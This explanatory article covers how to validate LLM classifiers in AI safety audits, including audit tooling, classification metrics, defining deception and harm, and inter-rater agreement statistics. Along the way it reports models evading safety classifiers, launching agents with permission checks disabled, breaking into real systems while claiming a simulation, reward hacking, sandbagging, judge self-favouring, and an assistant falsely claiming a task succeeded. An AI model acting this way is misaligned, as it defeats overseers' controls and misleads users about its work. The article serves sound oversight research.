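# Validating LLM classifiers used in AI safety audits

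## What an LLM classifier does in a safety audit

An LLM classifier, also called a judge, is a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) prompted or trained to assign a label or score to a text. In AI safety work, the text is usually another model's output, and typical labels are "harmful", "deceptive" or the name of a value the output expresses. Developers and outside evaluators use these classifiers in safety audits, which are systematic checks for harmful or unwanted behavior in an AI system. Validating a classifier means gathering evidence that its labels can support the conclusions an auditor wants to draw from them.

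*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) uses "audit" more narrowly, to mean the rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims by a third party with deep access to non-public information. In the broader sense, a developer can also audit its own models, and this is still common. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in-house, according to the models' *System Card* (2026), though it and other companies have since pledged to work with outside auditors (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

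Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) lists the decisions that the company's safety evaluations inform: whether a model is ready for release, which safeguards should accompany it, and what the next round of safety training should target. When the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a particular set of evaluations. If a classifier produced those scores, its mistakes can make that claim wrong.

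### Why auditors hand the reading to a model

Auditors examine transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did in a conversation or while working on a task with software tools. They can now produce transcripts far faster than people can read them. With Petri, an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic released, a researcher writes a short "seed instruction" describing a situation to explore, such as an AI assistant finding evidence of fraud in its employer's files. A second language model, the auditor agent, plays the user, invents the necessary tools and documents, and converses with the model under test over many turns. A judge model then scores the finished transcript on several dimensions, such as deception and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth), and the tool passes the most worrying transcripts to people. In the pilot, Anthropic ran 111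 seed instructions on 14 models, for 1,554 pairings. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, was developed with the UK AI Security Institute's red team and comes with more than 170 seeds.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic generated tens of thousands of targeted transcripts, and its experts read hundreds of them, probably about one in a hundred. Searches for past incidents involve even more transcripts. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. To look for more cases, the company searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and ran Claude on the 9.2 million it flagged. At a minute each, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read the flagged transcripts alone. Outside investigators also have too much to read. METR (2026),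 a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had to delegate much of its analysis of a break-in by OpenAI's agents to "often-unreliable AI agents".

Reading a small random sample of completions is likely to miss the behaviour if it is rare, as it often is. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, the model worked around safety classifiers or started helper agents with permission checks switched off in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions. A random sample of 1,000 of those completions would have at least a 90% chance of containing no such case.

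### From transcript to label

A classifier needs a prompt that contains the task, the text to be labelled, and a fixed answer format. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) includes a minimal baseline prompt that gives the classifier a user's input and a model's output and requires it to return only "safe" or "unsafe". The prompt doesn't define harm, so the label depends on the notion of harm the classifier learned in training. The usual remedy is a rubric, which is a set of written instructions for when a label applies. *Beyond Binary Labels* uses a separate rubric for each test prompt. A language model drafts the rubric, a second pass checks and repairs it, and the classifier then receives it with the prompt, the response and the safety category filled in.

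The output can also be a number. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a study of how models handle causal claims, Claude Opus 4.7 used a rubric to give each of 480 responses a single digit from 0 to 3. A classifier can also return several outputs at once. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) append a short instruction after each of Claude's replies to users. Claude then returns a verdict on whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the type of harm, a priority score for human review, whether it refused, and a one-sentence explanation.

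A score becomes a label once someone picks a cut-off. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes an example from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge scored each audit transcript from 1 to 10 for signs in the model's internal activity that the model treated the situation as a test. Anthropic counted scores of 6 or higher, the range reserved for cases where this awareness was tied to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this cut-off in 43% of its transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. A different cut-off would have given different rates, and possibly a different order among the last three models.

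Auditors cannot assume that the classifier's output is correct. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) notes that LLM judges can come close to human-level agreement on open-ended answers. It also lists known faults: results shift with the wording of the prompt, and judges tend to favour longer answers and their own output.

### A worked example

Suppose an auditor has 10,000 conversations between users and an AI model and wants to know which of them contain deception by the model. Under the auditor's rubric, 200 do. An LLM classifier flags 180 of these and wrongly flags 490 others. All these numbers are invented.

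| | Deceptive | Not deceptive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The column headings depend on reference labels, the labels that an auditor treats as correct when checking a classifier. They may come from one rater (a person who labels items by the rubric), from a consensus of several raters, or from another model. An auditor would normally obtain them for only a smaller set of the 10,000 conversations, called the validation sample, but in this example every conversation has one. Five measures can be calculated from the table.

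| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of all items that are true cases | 200 / 10,000 = 2% |
| Accuracy | Share of all items that the classifier labels correctly | (180 + 9,310) / 10,000 = 94.9% |
| Recall | Share of true cases that the classifier flags | 180 / 200 = 90% |
| Specificity | Share of non-cases that the classifier leaves unflagged | 9,310 / 9,800 = 95% |
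| Precision | Share of flagged items that are true cases | 180 / 670 = 27% |

Accuracy is the most familiar of the five, but it is close to useless on its own when the behaviour is rare. A classifier that labels every conversation "no" has a recall of zero, yet its accuracy is 98%, higher than the 94.9% in the table, because it gets all 9,800 honest conversations right.

A classifier's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends on how common deception is in the conversations it screens. If 200 of 10,000 conversations are deceptive, a classifier with 90% recall and 95% specificity correctly flags 180 of them but also flags 490 of the 9,800 honest ones, so nearly three of every four flags are false. If 2,000 of the 10,000 were deceptive, the same recall and specificity would yield 1,800 correct flags and 400 false ones, a precision of 82%.

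Studies report different measures. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a survey of medical applications, finds that studies often report accuracy, precision and recall when the judge assigns labels, and also use measures of average error when it assigns continuous scores. Many safety papers report a false-positive rate, which is 100% minus the specificity (5% in the example). Zhang and colleagues report that their method flags 78% of potentially harmful conversations at a false-positive rate of 1%. A stronger classifier supplied the reference labels, so the 78% is recall relative to that classifier's flags, and any harmful conversations it missed do not count against the method.

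### Flagging cases, estimating rates, ranking models

Auditors put the same labels to quite different uses, and a classifier can be good enough for one of them and poor for another.

One use is to flag individual cases for a person to review. In the example, reviewers would read 670 conversations instead of 10,000 and find 180 of the 200 deceptive ones. The 490 false flags take up reviewers' time but do little other harm, because a person checks each one. The 20 missed cases are worse because nobody will look at them. Anthropic missed a case this way in an earlier, smaller search of about 141,000 transcripts. The automated search that gathered the material overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access, which included one of the four break-ins.

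Auditors also want to know how often something happens. For this, individual labels can be wrong as long as the auditor knows how often the classifier errs in each direction and corrects for it. Without that correction, the estimate can be far off. The classifier in the example flags 6.7% of conversations, more than three times the true rate of 2%. Hall and Thompson (2026) distinguish these two uses in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*. They ran several recent models on transcripts that human reviewers at METR had labelled for misbehaviour. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the strongest models caught nearly all of the reward hacking (cheating on a task to get a high score) and around 80% of the sandbagging (hiding one's real abilities). Catching more cases brought more false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but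 look extremely useful for estimating average prevalence.

The remaining use is to rank models, or versions of one model. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 does slightly worse than Opus 5 on "overall misaligned behavior" in its automated audit and better than Mythos 5. In the Petri pilot, Anthropic ranked its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. A ranking can be correct even if the classifier makes many errors, as long as its error rates are the same for every model. Suppose a second model in the invented audit also deceives in 2% of conversations, but its writing style triggers fewer false flags. The classifier wrongly flags 3% of its honest conversations, compared with 5% for the first model. It would then flag 4.7% of the second model's conversations and 6.7% of the first's, so the second would look safer even though both deceive equally often. Such uneven errors may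 also occur in practice. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 grades transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude wrote them, which would matter if it judged a comparison between companies' models.

### Three kinds of evidence

The worked example assumed that 200 conversations were deceptive. In a real audit, someone has to establish that, and validation studies offer three kinds of evidence.

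The simplest validation measures accuracy against one rater. A person labels a sample of items by the rubric, without seeing the classifier's labels, and the auditor compares the two sets using measures like those above. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* uses this method. Its author, an expert in econometrics, scored responses blind, and those scores were the only ones used for comparison. Such a check shows whether the classifier labels texts as this particular rater would.

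Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which people who label the same items independently arrive at the same labels, so measuring it takes at least two raters. For *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a test of the values that AI agents express in their actions, three psychologists each scored 100 records of agents at work, without knowing which model had produced a record or how the judge had scored it. Researchers can then compare the raters with the classifier and also with one another, to see whether different people agree when they apply the same rubric to the same texts.

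A construct is the property that a label is meant to capture, such as harm, deception or a value, and it cannot be observed directly in the text. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports treating a score as a measure of that property. Anthropic found a case where this matters while using Petri to study whistleblowing, in which a model reports its employer's apparent wrongdoing on its own initiative. Models sometimes tried to report "wrongdoing" that the scenario described as plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Even if a classifier counted these attempts without error and every rater agreed with the count, it could be measuring either a drive to prevent harm or, as Anthropic suspects, a tendency to follow familiar story patterns. Evidence about construct validity helps an auditor judge which of these the count measures.

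### Why deception is harder to label than a credit card number

Some labels don't need this much validation. One example is a classifier that finds credit card numbers in chat logs. A card number has a known length and a check digit that anyone can verify, and the issuer can confirm whether the account exists. If two raters disagree about a string of digits, they can find out who is right.

Whether a model is being deceptive can't be looked up. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) point out in *TASTE* that detecting deception depends on accurately attributing beliefs and intentions to a model, which is difficult. They argue that for the hardest tasks of this sort, researchers have to use human judgment as the ground truth, and people often disagree. They studied the quality of AI safety research proposals. They had experienced researchers discuss their disagreements and kept only judgments made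 with strong confidence. Even so, they estimate that human researchers agree with the resulting labels 77% of the time.

The break-ins that Anthropic investigated show how hard it can be to label even one transcript. Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while repeatedly stating in its written reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first took these statements more or less at face value and reported that Claude had apparently believed the targets were simulated. It then reran parts of the episode with altered evidence and examined the model's internal activity. It concluded that the reasoning had been biased towards the simulation explanation, and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said. The analysis of the model's internals only "weakly" suggested a gap between its statements and its internal state. A rater who saw only the transcript could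 defend either "honest mistake" or "deceptive", and no record exists that would prove either label wrong.

Harm is also difficult to rate because the rater has to predict it. Anthropic describes a safety evaluation as assessing whether a response makes harm more or less likely and how severe the harm would be. When a user asks for the appropriate dose of a drug, the likelihood and severity of harm depend on who is asking and what they do next, and the transcript may not show either.

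LLM judges have been tested least on material that requires interpretation. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reviews studies in which judges matched human scores fairly well on tasks with explicit criteria, such as marking short answers and essays, and finds that their reliability on less structured tasks has been studied too little. One response is to make the criteria more explicit. Raters for *Agent-ValueBench* had to score only observable behaviour, without inferring hidden intent, and give the lower defensible score when in doubt. Rules like these probably make it easier for raters to agree, but they would also remove intent from a deception rubric, and on most accounts intent is what separates a lie from a mistake.

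## Defining harm, deception or a value before labelling it

An auditor who tells raters to ignore intent has decided, perhaps without noticing, what "deceptive" will mean in the results. Political scientists faced this problem long before AI auditors did, because they also score contested concepts, such as democracy. Robert Adcock and David Collier proposed a way to break the problem into parts in *Measurement Validity* (2002), and researchers who study LLM judges have since adopted it.

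### Four levels between a word and a label

Adcock and Collier's scheme has four levels. The background concept is everything people mean by a word, and the systematized concept is the particular definition a researcher adopts. Indicators are the procedures for scoring cases, and scores are the results.

| Level | In an audit for deception |
|---|---|
| Background concept | Lies, half-truths, bluffs, flattery, camouflage |
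| Systematized concept | "The model states something that it represents as false" |
| Indicator | The rubric, the rest of the prompt, the judge model and the cut-off |
| Score | "Deceptive", for one transcript |

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, apply this scheme to LLM judges. Under it, a score is valid if it accurately reflects the chosen definition, and whether that definition is good is a separate question. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, complain that machine-learning researchers often go straight from a word to an instrument for measuring it, without first defining the word, which makes it hard to know what they have measured.

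Each step can leave something out, and whatever a definition omits will be missing from every later measurement. Wallach and colleagues, for example, define text that demeans social groups by a list of patterns, such as likening a group to animals, objects or a disease. A colleague might notice that the list omits common slurs, and disabled people might add that it omits calling them "inspirational".

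A rubric can also fail to match its definition, and one researcher lost a published finding because of this. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) studied teams of three AI agents planning a trip, one of which had the wrong destination in its instructions, to test whether errors spread when every agent receives its teammates' full output. A preprint concluded that they did. In a later, unpublished version of the experiment, a judge compared each output with six facts and flagged any statement incompatible with them. The average share of facts flagged rose from 0.289 to 0.554 when the agents saw each other's work. But an agent that writes "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona" has mentioned a wrong value without asserting it.

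Rodrigues then had three judges from different vendors sort the statements. Call the rate at which outputs assert a wrong value *H*<sub>A</sub>, and the rate at which they only attribute one to another source *H*<sub>T</sub>. A judge that flags every mention measures the sum of the two, so the apparent effect of sharing outputs is

Δ*H*<sub>M</sub> = Δ*H*<sub>A</sub> + Δ*H*<sub>T</sub>

On the new labels, the effect was 0.1996. Nearly all of it consisted of agents reporting a teammate's error (0.2204), and the change in assertions (−0.0208) was indistinguishable from zero. Running more trials would not have helped, because sharing outputs itself increased the number of wrongly flagged statements. Rodrigues withdrew the claim. The correction is also uncertain, because the new labels come from LLMs too and people have not yet checked them. Some later trials with Claude judges showed a small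 increase in assertions under a looser counting rule.

Finally, a judge may not apply the rubric as written. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that LLM judges frequently follow their own reading of a criterion instead of the instructions. Researchers can be careless with criteria too. Chehbouni and colleagues examined three papers that had LLM judges rate the fluency of summaries from an existing benchmark. One used the benchmark's definition but mixed in "disfluency", a speech disorder, another wrote its own definition, and the third gave none.

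### Harm: complying, helping or causing damage

Many working definitions of harmful output come from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) could not always reproduce the success rates in earlier papers, partly because those papers defined success differently. Depending on the paper, success meant that the model did not refuse, that it made a substantive attempt at an answer, or that its answer fulfilled the dangerous aim.

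*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six commonly used evaluators and finds that they differ in what they count as a successful jailbreak. JailbreakRadar counts indirect, incomplete or fictionalized help as a success. StrongReject scores how specific and convincing the answer is, and JailMeter requires a sufficiently complete one. If a model responded to a request for a phishing email with a short story that quotes two vague lines from one, JailbreakRadar would probably count that as a success and JailMeter probably would not. Some researchers have instead used toxicity classifiers, which measure something different. Mu points out that a reply can be toxic without answering the request, and that dangerous answers are sometimes polite.

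None of these definitions requires actual damage, which a transcript rarely shows. Maple and colleagues build on a safety benchmark that covers only hazards visible in a single response, not harm from repeated interactions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) mentions the concern that chatbots may amplify delusional thinking in vulnerable users by validating too much of what they say. The benchmark excludes this harm, which can occur even if no single message complies with a bad request.

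For some categories, the text itself is the harm. A defamatory article or a list of someone's personal data contains no instructions, but Maple and colleagues can still give it their top score for enabling harm because it is complete and ready to use.

### Deception: falsehood, belief and intent

The loosest definition of deception is saying something false, which includes honest mistakes, such as a wrong answer about an event that happened after the model's training data ends. A narrower definition counts only statements that the model itself represents as false, meaning that it believes X but says not-X. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind focus mainly on what they call strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. This definition depends on intent, and it arguably also covers some true statements, since a speaker can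 mislead by choosing which truths to tell.

Belief and intent are hard to attribute to a model. Smith and colleagues explain that if we know two of an agent's beliefs, goals and actions, we can often guess the third. They give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play. The dog may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, the second explanation looks better. We have a fair idea of what animals want, but we are often unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its goals, so several combinations of the two fit the same transcript.

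A model's beliefs also seem to shift with the prompt. Smith and colleagues gave Google's Gemini a system prompt (the standing instructions for a conversation) stating that it was Qwen, a different company's model. They found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim, and concluded that the prompt had changed its belief about itself rather than made it lie. They also tried a prompt from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, which cast Gemini as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini assured the President that all was well, but it also described its own ramrod posture and unflinching gaze, in the style of a novel. MASK would label the reply dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed the situation was real. A deception rubric therefore needs a rule for role-play, so that raters don't each invent their own.

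### One false claim under three definitions

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to save a report. The assistant calls its file tool, the call fails, and the assistant replies, "I've saved the file." Whether this is deception depends on the definition and on what the rater can see.

| Definition | Reply only | Reply and tool log | Reply, log and reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | Can't tell | Yes | Yes |
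| Statement the model represents as false | Can't tell | No if the error never reached the model; otherwise likely | Yes if the trace acknowledges the failure; otherwise still open |
| Intent to mislead | Can't tell | Can't tell | Yes if the trace states the aim; otherwise still open |

An auditor applying the false-statement definition needs only the log, provided the log is accurate. A tool can report an error after writing the file, so a careful auditor would also look for the file.

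Whether the model represented its statement as false depends first on whether it received the error message before it replied. If the tool failed silently, the assistant had no information about the failure, and even if the message was there, the assistant may have missed it. A reasoning trace, the working text that a model writes before its answer, can resolve this. If the trace contains "The save failed" and the reply is "I've saved the file", there is little doubt that the model represented its statement as false. Smith and colleagues consider later actions that contradict the assistant's words the most convincing evidence, such as when it claims success and then tries to save the file again without telling the user.

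To show intent, the auditor would want a line in the trace such as "the user is in a hurry, so I'll say it worked". Without one, the auditor can rerun the case with details changed, such as whether the user can see the folder. If the assistant claims success equally often either way, it probably has a habit of reporting success rather than a plan to mislead.

A reasoning trace that doesn't mention a failure is weak evidence that the failure was benign. Smith and colleagues warn that traces don't always reflect the process that produced the answer, and that an auditor who labels by the trace alone will mark any deception it doesn't mention as benign.

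These choices can greatly change an audit's headline number. For example, among 100 false claims of this kind, the error might have reached the model in 80, and the trace might contain an acknowledgement of the failure in 30 and a stated wish to mislead in 4. An auditor could then report 100, 80, 30 or 4 cases of deception from the same transcripts.

### Values: words, conduct and where the names come from

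Suppose an assistant tells a user that privacy matters, then uploads the user's contacts to an outside service to finish a task. A classifier of expressed values should label the reply "privacy". But the same label would mislead an auditor who wants to know which values govern the assistant's behaviour. That auditor needs to see what the assistant does in many situations where protecting privacy conflicts with another goal.

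Even a definition limited to expressed values needs a rule for views that the model writes at a user's request. If a user asks for a speech in praise of tradition, the model's text will praise tradition without committing the model to that value.

The auditor also has to decide whether to give raters a fixed list of values or let them name their own. With a fixed list, every rater answers the same questions and the auditor can compare models, but a value that isn't on the list goes unrecorded or gets recorded under the nearest heading. Raters who name values freely can record things nobody expected, but someone then has to decide whether "honesty", "candour" and "transparency" are one value or three. OpenAI combined the two methods when it asked about 1,000 people from 19 countries what they wanted from chatbot replies. For each prompt, participants rated six listed criteria and could add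 their own. Nobody else saw the added criteria, so the study can't show whether other people would have shared them.

Lists from human psychology carry a further risk. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a checklist for people who use LLM judges, criticises researchers who give language models psychological tests designed for humans without first redefining what the tests measure.

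### Before the full labelling run

Four precautions catch many of these problems early.

An auditor can show the definition to people who know the subject and ask what it misses. These people are not always AI researchers. *LLJ Cards* cites a study in which annotators familiar with gang-related activity disagreed strongly with those who weren't. If the auditor skips this review, the classifier may report no cases of a certain kind only because the rubric omits them, and the auditor may mistake this for good news. Comparing the classifier with human raters won't expose the gap if they used the same rubric.

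When a definition has several parts, raters can score each part separately. Maple and colleagues give a reply two scores from 0 to 2, one for whether it treats the hazardous behaviour as acceptable ("legitimization") and one for whether it materially helps someone carry it out ("enablement"). A reply that condemns bomb-making but explains how to do it scores 0 on the first and 2 on the second. A separate document specifies which scores count as a violation (for most categories, a 2 on either), so MLCommons, the benchmark's publisher, can change the threshold without rewriting the rubric.

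Nine reviewers tried this on 40 replies. Their agreement was 0.88 on the final verdict but only 0.54 on legitimization and 0.63 on enablement, so they often reached the same verdict while disagreeing about the parts. A single safe-or-unsafe label would have hidden this. Maple and colleagues note that splitting the judgment makes disagreement visible but doesn't by itself show that raters have become more reliable. In Mu's comparison, the two evaluators that agreed best with human labels, JADES and StrongReject, both break the judgment into parts. That is encouraging, but JADES and one of the two test sets came from the same team, which may have built its own idea of success into both.

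Splitting a label into parts helps less if one of the parts is as vague as the original word. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six LLM judges answer six yes-or-no questions about each reply: whether it refused, was safe, was helpful, explained its decision, gave warnings and attended to cultural cues. On advice in regulated fields such as finance, Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only judge to mark most replies unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. With one overall score per reply, an auditor would have seen that the judges disagreed, but not that the disagreement came from the word "safe".

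Borderline examples show raters and judges where a definition stops applying. The most useful ones probably come in pairs that differ in one detail. For example, a model might say "I've saved the file" after an error it could see in one case and after a silent failure in the other. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit leaves the construct unchanged and change it when a small edit alters the construct. Judges that scored 0.945 on the first requirement scored only 0.319 on the second. A classifier built only from flagrant examples may therefore look reliable but misjudge close cases.

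The last precaution is a pilot round. *LLJ Cards* recommends a small trial on a mix of random and hard cases, after which the auditor revises the rubric or even the definition. It helps to have the raters discuss their disagreements. When Baig and colleagues did this, some disagreements turned out to be real differences of opinion, while others arose because one person had misread the text. Discussion, together with keeping only confident ratings, raised estimated agreement from 53% to 68%. Without a pilot, an auditor may discover an ambiguity only after thousands of labels and have to start again. Rodrigues couldn't start again for the original preprint because its runs had saved the judge's summaries but not the agents' outputs.

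### Is any such definition arbitrary?

A sceptic might object that even a careful definition of deception is arbitrary. People disagree about what deception is, no experiment will settle the question, and a company can pick whichever definition gives it the lowest rate of deception.

Looking back on his work with Collier, Adcock largely accepts the premise. He advises scholars to justify definitions by the goals and context of their research instead of treating them as right or wrong. Some definitions are still better than others by that standard. An auditor who wants to know whether users can rely on an assistant's reports has good reason to count every false "saved", whatever the model believed. An auditor who worries that a model is hiding its aims from its developers needs evidence of intent, because a count of all false statements would mix the few relevant cases with many ordinary mistakes.

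Stating the definition also lets other people dispute it. Wallach and colleagues argue that when researchers leave a definition implicit, many of their choices are visible only through the measurement instruments, which outsiders find hard to engage with. If a report states that "we counted a false statement as deceptive only if the reasoning trace acknowledged it", a consumer group can object to that rule.

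Publishing a definition opens it to criticism, but the definition can still be self-serving. Adcock reports a complaint from interpretive social scientists, who study how people understand their own world, that researchers tend to favour the meanings that matter to them over those that matter to the people concerned. A user who lost a report after reading "I've saved the file" may well call that deception, whatever the trace shows. Many readers will see only the headline rate and assume their own definition. Auditors can reduce such misreadings by naming a measure after what it counts, such as "false claims of completed actions" instead of "deception", even if the name is clumsier.

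## Measuring whether human raters agree

Two careful people can read the same rubric and label the same transcript differently. If a single rater labels the whole validation sample, the auditor can't tell whether this happens. Suppose that rater labels every false claim to have saved a file as deceptive, while most people who read the rubric would exempt cases where the save failed without an error message. A classifier tuned to the rater's labels would make the same judgments as the rater, and its high accuracy would look like evidence that it detects deception. Having the same rater label everything twice would show only whether the rater is consistent.

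Having a second person label the same items shows how much the labels depend on the rater. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), three people judged the same 50 AI responses to medical questions. Two of them considered 52% and 54% of the responses appropriate, while the third considered 70% appropriate. An audit using only the third rater would have reported a noticeably safer system. Raters have to work independently, because a rater who sees the other's labels, or the classifier's, may defer to them and inflate the agreement.

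The obvious measure is the share of items that both raters label the same way, but some of that agreement is due to chance. In a 2012 introduction to the subject, McHugh credits the statistician Jacob Cohen with pointing out that raters who don't know the answer will still sometimes agree. Cohen developed Cohen's kappa to correct for this.

### Cohen's kappa on 200 items

Suppose raters A and B each label 200 transcripts as deceptive or not. These numbers are invented.

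| | B: deceptive | B: not deceptive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: deceptive | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| A: not deceptive | 10 | 170 | 180 |
| Total | 22 | 178 | 200 |

They agree on 12 + 170 = 182 items, or 91%. Now imagine that both had labelled at random but had used "deceptive" as often as they really did, 10% of the time for A and 11% for B. Both would say "deceptive" on 0.10 × 0.11 = 1.1% of items and "not deceptive" on 0.90 × 0.89 = 80.1%, so they would agree on 81.2% by chance. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by the most that the raters could have gained over chance:

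κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>) = (0.91 − 0.812) / (1 − 0.812) = 0.098 / 0.188 ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Here the raters achieved about half of the possible improvement over chance. Kappa is much lower than the 91% raw agreement because 170 of the 182 agreements concern transcripts that neither rater found deceptive. Of the 30 transcripts that at least one rater called deceptive, they agreed on only 12.

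### The dispute over rare labels

Kappa depends heavily on prevalence. Suppose the raters again agree on 91% of the 200 items, but the labels split evenly. Both raters label 91 items yes and 91 items no, and they disagree on 18, with 9 in each direction. Chance agreement is then 50%, and kappa is 0.41 / 0.50 = 0.82. Kappas from two studies may therefore differ because the behaviour was more common in one than in the other.

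Kappa can be 0 even when raters agree on almost every item. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters gave the same score to 13 of 14 AI models on one attribute, and kappa was 0. This always happens when one rater gives every item the same label and the other doesn't, because observed and chance agreement are then equal. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, also reports kappas of 0.000 for this reason. Vishnubhotla and colleagues published raw agreement beside the chance-corrected coefficients because of skewed labels, which are common in safety work.

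Statisticians disagree about whether this behaviour is a fault. Kilem Gwet, who calls kappa "unstable" in *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, proposed an alternative called AC1. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term, 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of yes labels. Gwet assumes that raters guess on only some items, as if flipping a coin, and are certain about the rest. This is plausible for an audit, where some items, such as a soup recipe, are clearly not deceptive. In the table above, π is 0.105, the chance term is 0.188, and AC1 is 0.89. AC1 became more popular after *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013) applied both coefficients to diagnoses of personality disorders.

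Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that Gwet's chance term is the rate at which two random raters would *disagree*. In the worked example, random labelling would produce agreement on 81.2% of items and disagreement on the other 18.8%. As a label becomes rarer, chance agreement becomes more likely, yet AC1 rises for a given level of observed agreement. Vach and Gerke illustrate the problem with an example that also applies to a rare label. Suppose two raters each flag 10% of the transcripts but never flag the same one. They still agree on 80% of the transcripts, the lowest agreement possible at those rates. Kappa is −0.11, and AC1 is 0.76.

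In audits of rare behaviour, two raters who never pick out the same deceptive transcript don't share a working notion of deception, even if their agreement coefficient is 0.76. But a kappa near zero doesn't prove that the rubric is bad. If one rater never used the rarer label, the sample can't show whether the two would recognise the same cases. The auditor then needs to add more transcripts that are likely to show the behaviour, though the new kappa will describe that sample and not ordinary traffic. Publishing all four counts from the two-by-two table of the raters' labels lets readers calculate whichever coefficient they trust.

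### Scores, larger panels and missing labels

Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike, which wastes information when the labels have an order. On a harm scale from 0 to 3, a 2 against a 3 is a smaller disagreement than a 0 against a 3. Weighted kappa, which Cohen introduced in 1968, gives partial credit for near misses. The common quadratic version, which *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) uses, increases the penalty with the square of the distance, so a three-point gap carries nine times the penalty of a one-point gap.

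Weighted kappa's partial credit for near agreement can be too generous if the auditor later applies a cut-off. Raters in the geospatial study often differed by one level on how easy a model was to obtain and run, but weighted kappa was 0.912. All these disagreements were between levels 2 and 3. If an audit had counted level 3 as a pass, each would have changed a verdict. An auditor who uses a cut-off should also calculate plain kappa on the final yes-or-no labels.

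Krippendorff's alpha suits studies with more than two raters, or studies where some raters don't label every item. It compares the observed disagreement with the amount expected by chance, and has versions for categories, ordered labels and numbers. Like kappa, it is low when nearly all items receive the same label.

For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items rather than from the raters. It comes in several forms.

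An intraclass correlation can measure either consistency, which ignores a constant difference between raters, or absolute agreement, which counts it as disagreement. If rater A always scores a reply one point higher than rater B, their consistency is perfect although they never give the same score. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both forms, because a higher value for consistency than for absolute agreement reveals this kind of systematic bias.

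The other choice is whether to report the reliability of a single rater or of a panel's average. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports an alpha of only 0.571 for one annotator's grade, but an intraclass correlation of 0.802 for the panel's average grade. Averaging cancels some of the individual noise. The higher figure is the right one if the reference labels are panel averages, but it doesn't apply to an audit in which one person labels each item.

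### What counts as good agreement

Many papers describe kappa values in words, using a scale from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). Values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch chose these cutoffs for an example about clinical diagnosis and called them arbitrary. *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging* points this out and reports that most of the studies it reviewed used them anyway. The scale also doesn't apply to other coefficients. Agreement on the 200 transcripts would be "moderate" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1, which is why Vach and Gerke reject using the scale for AC1.

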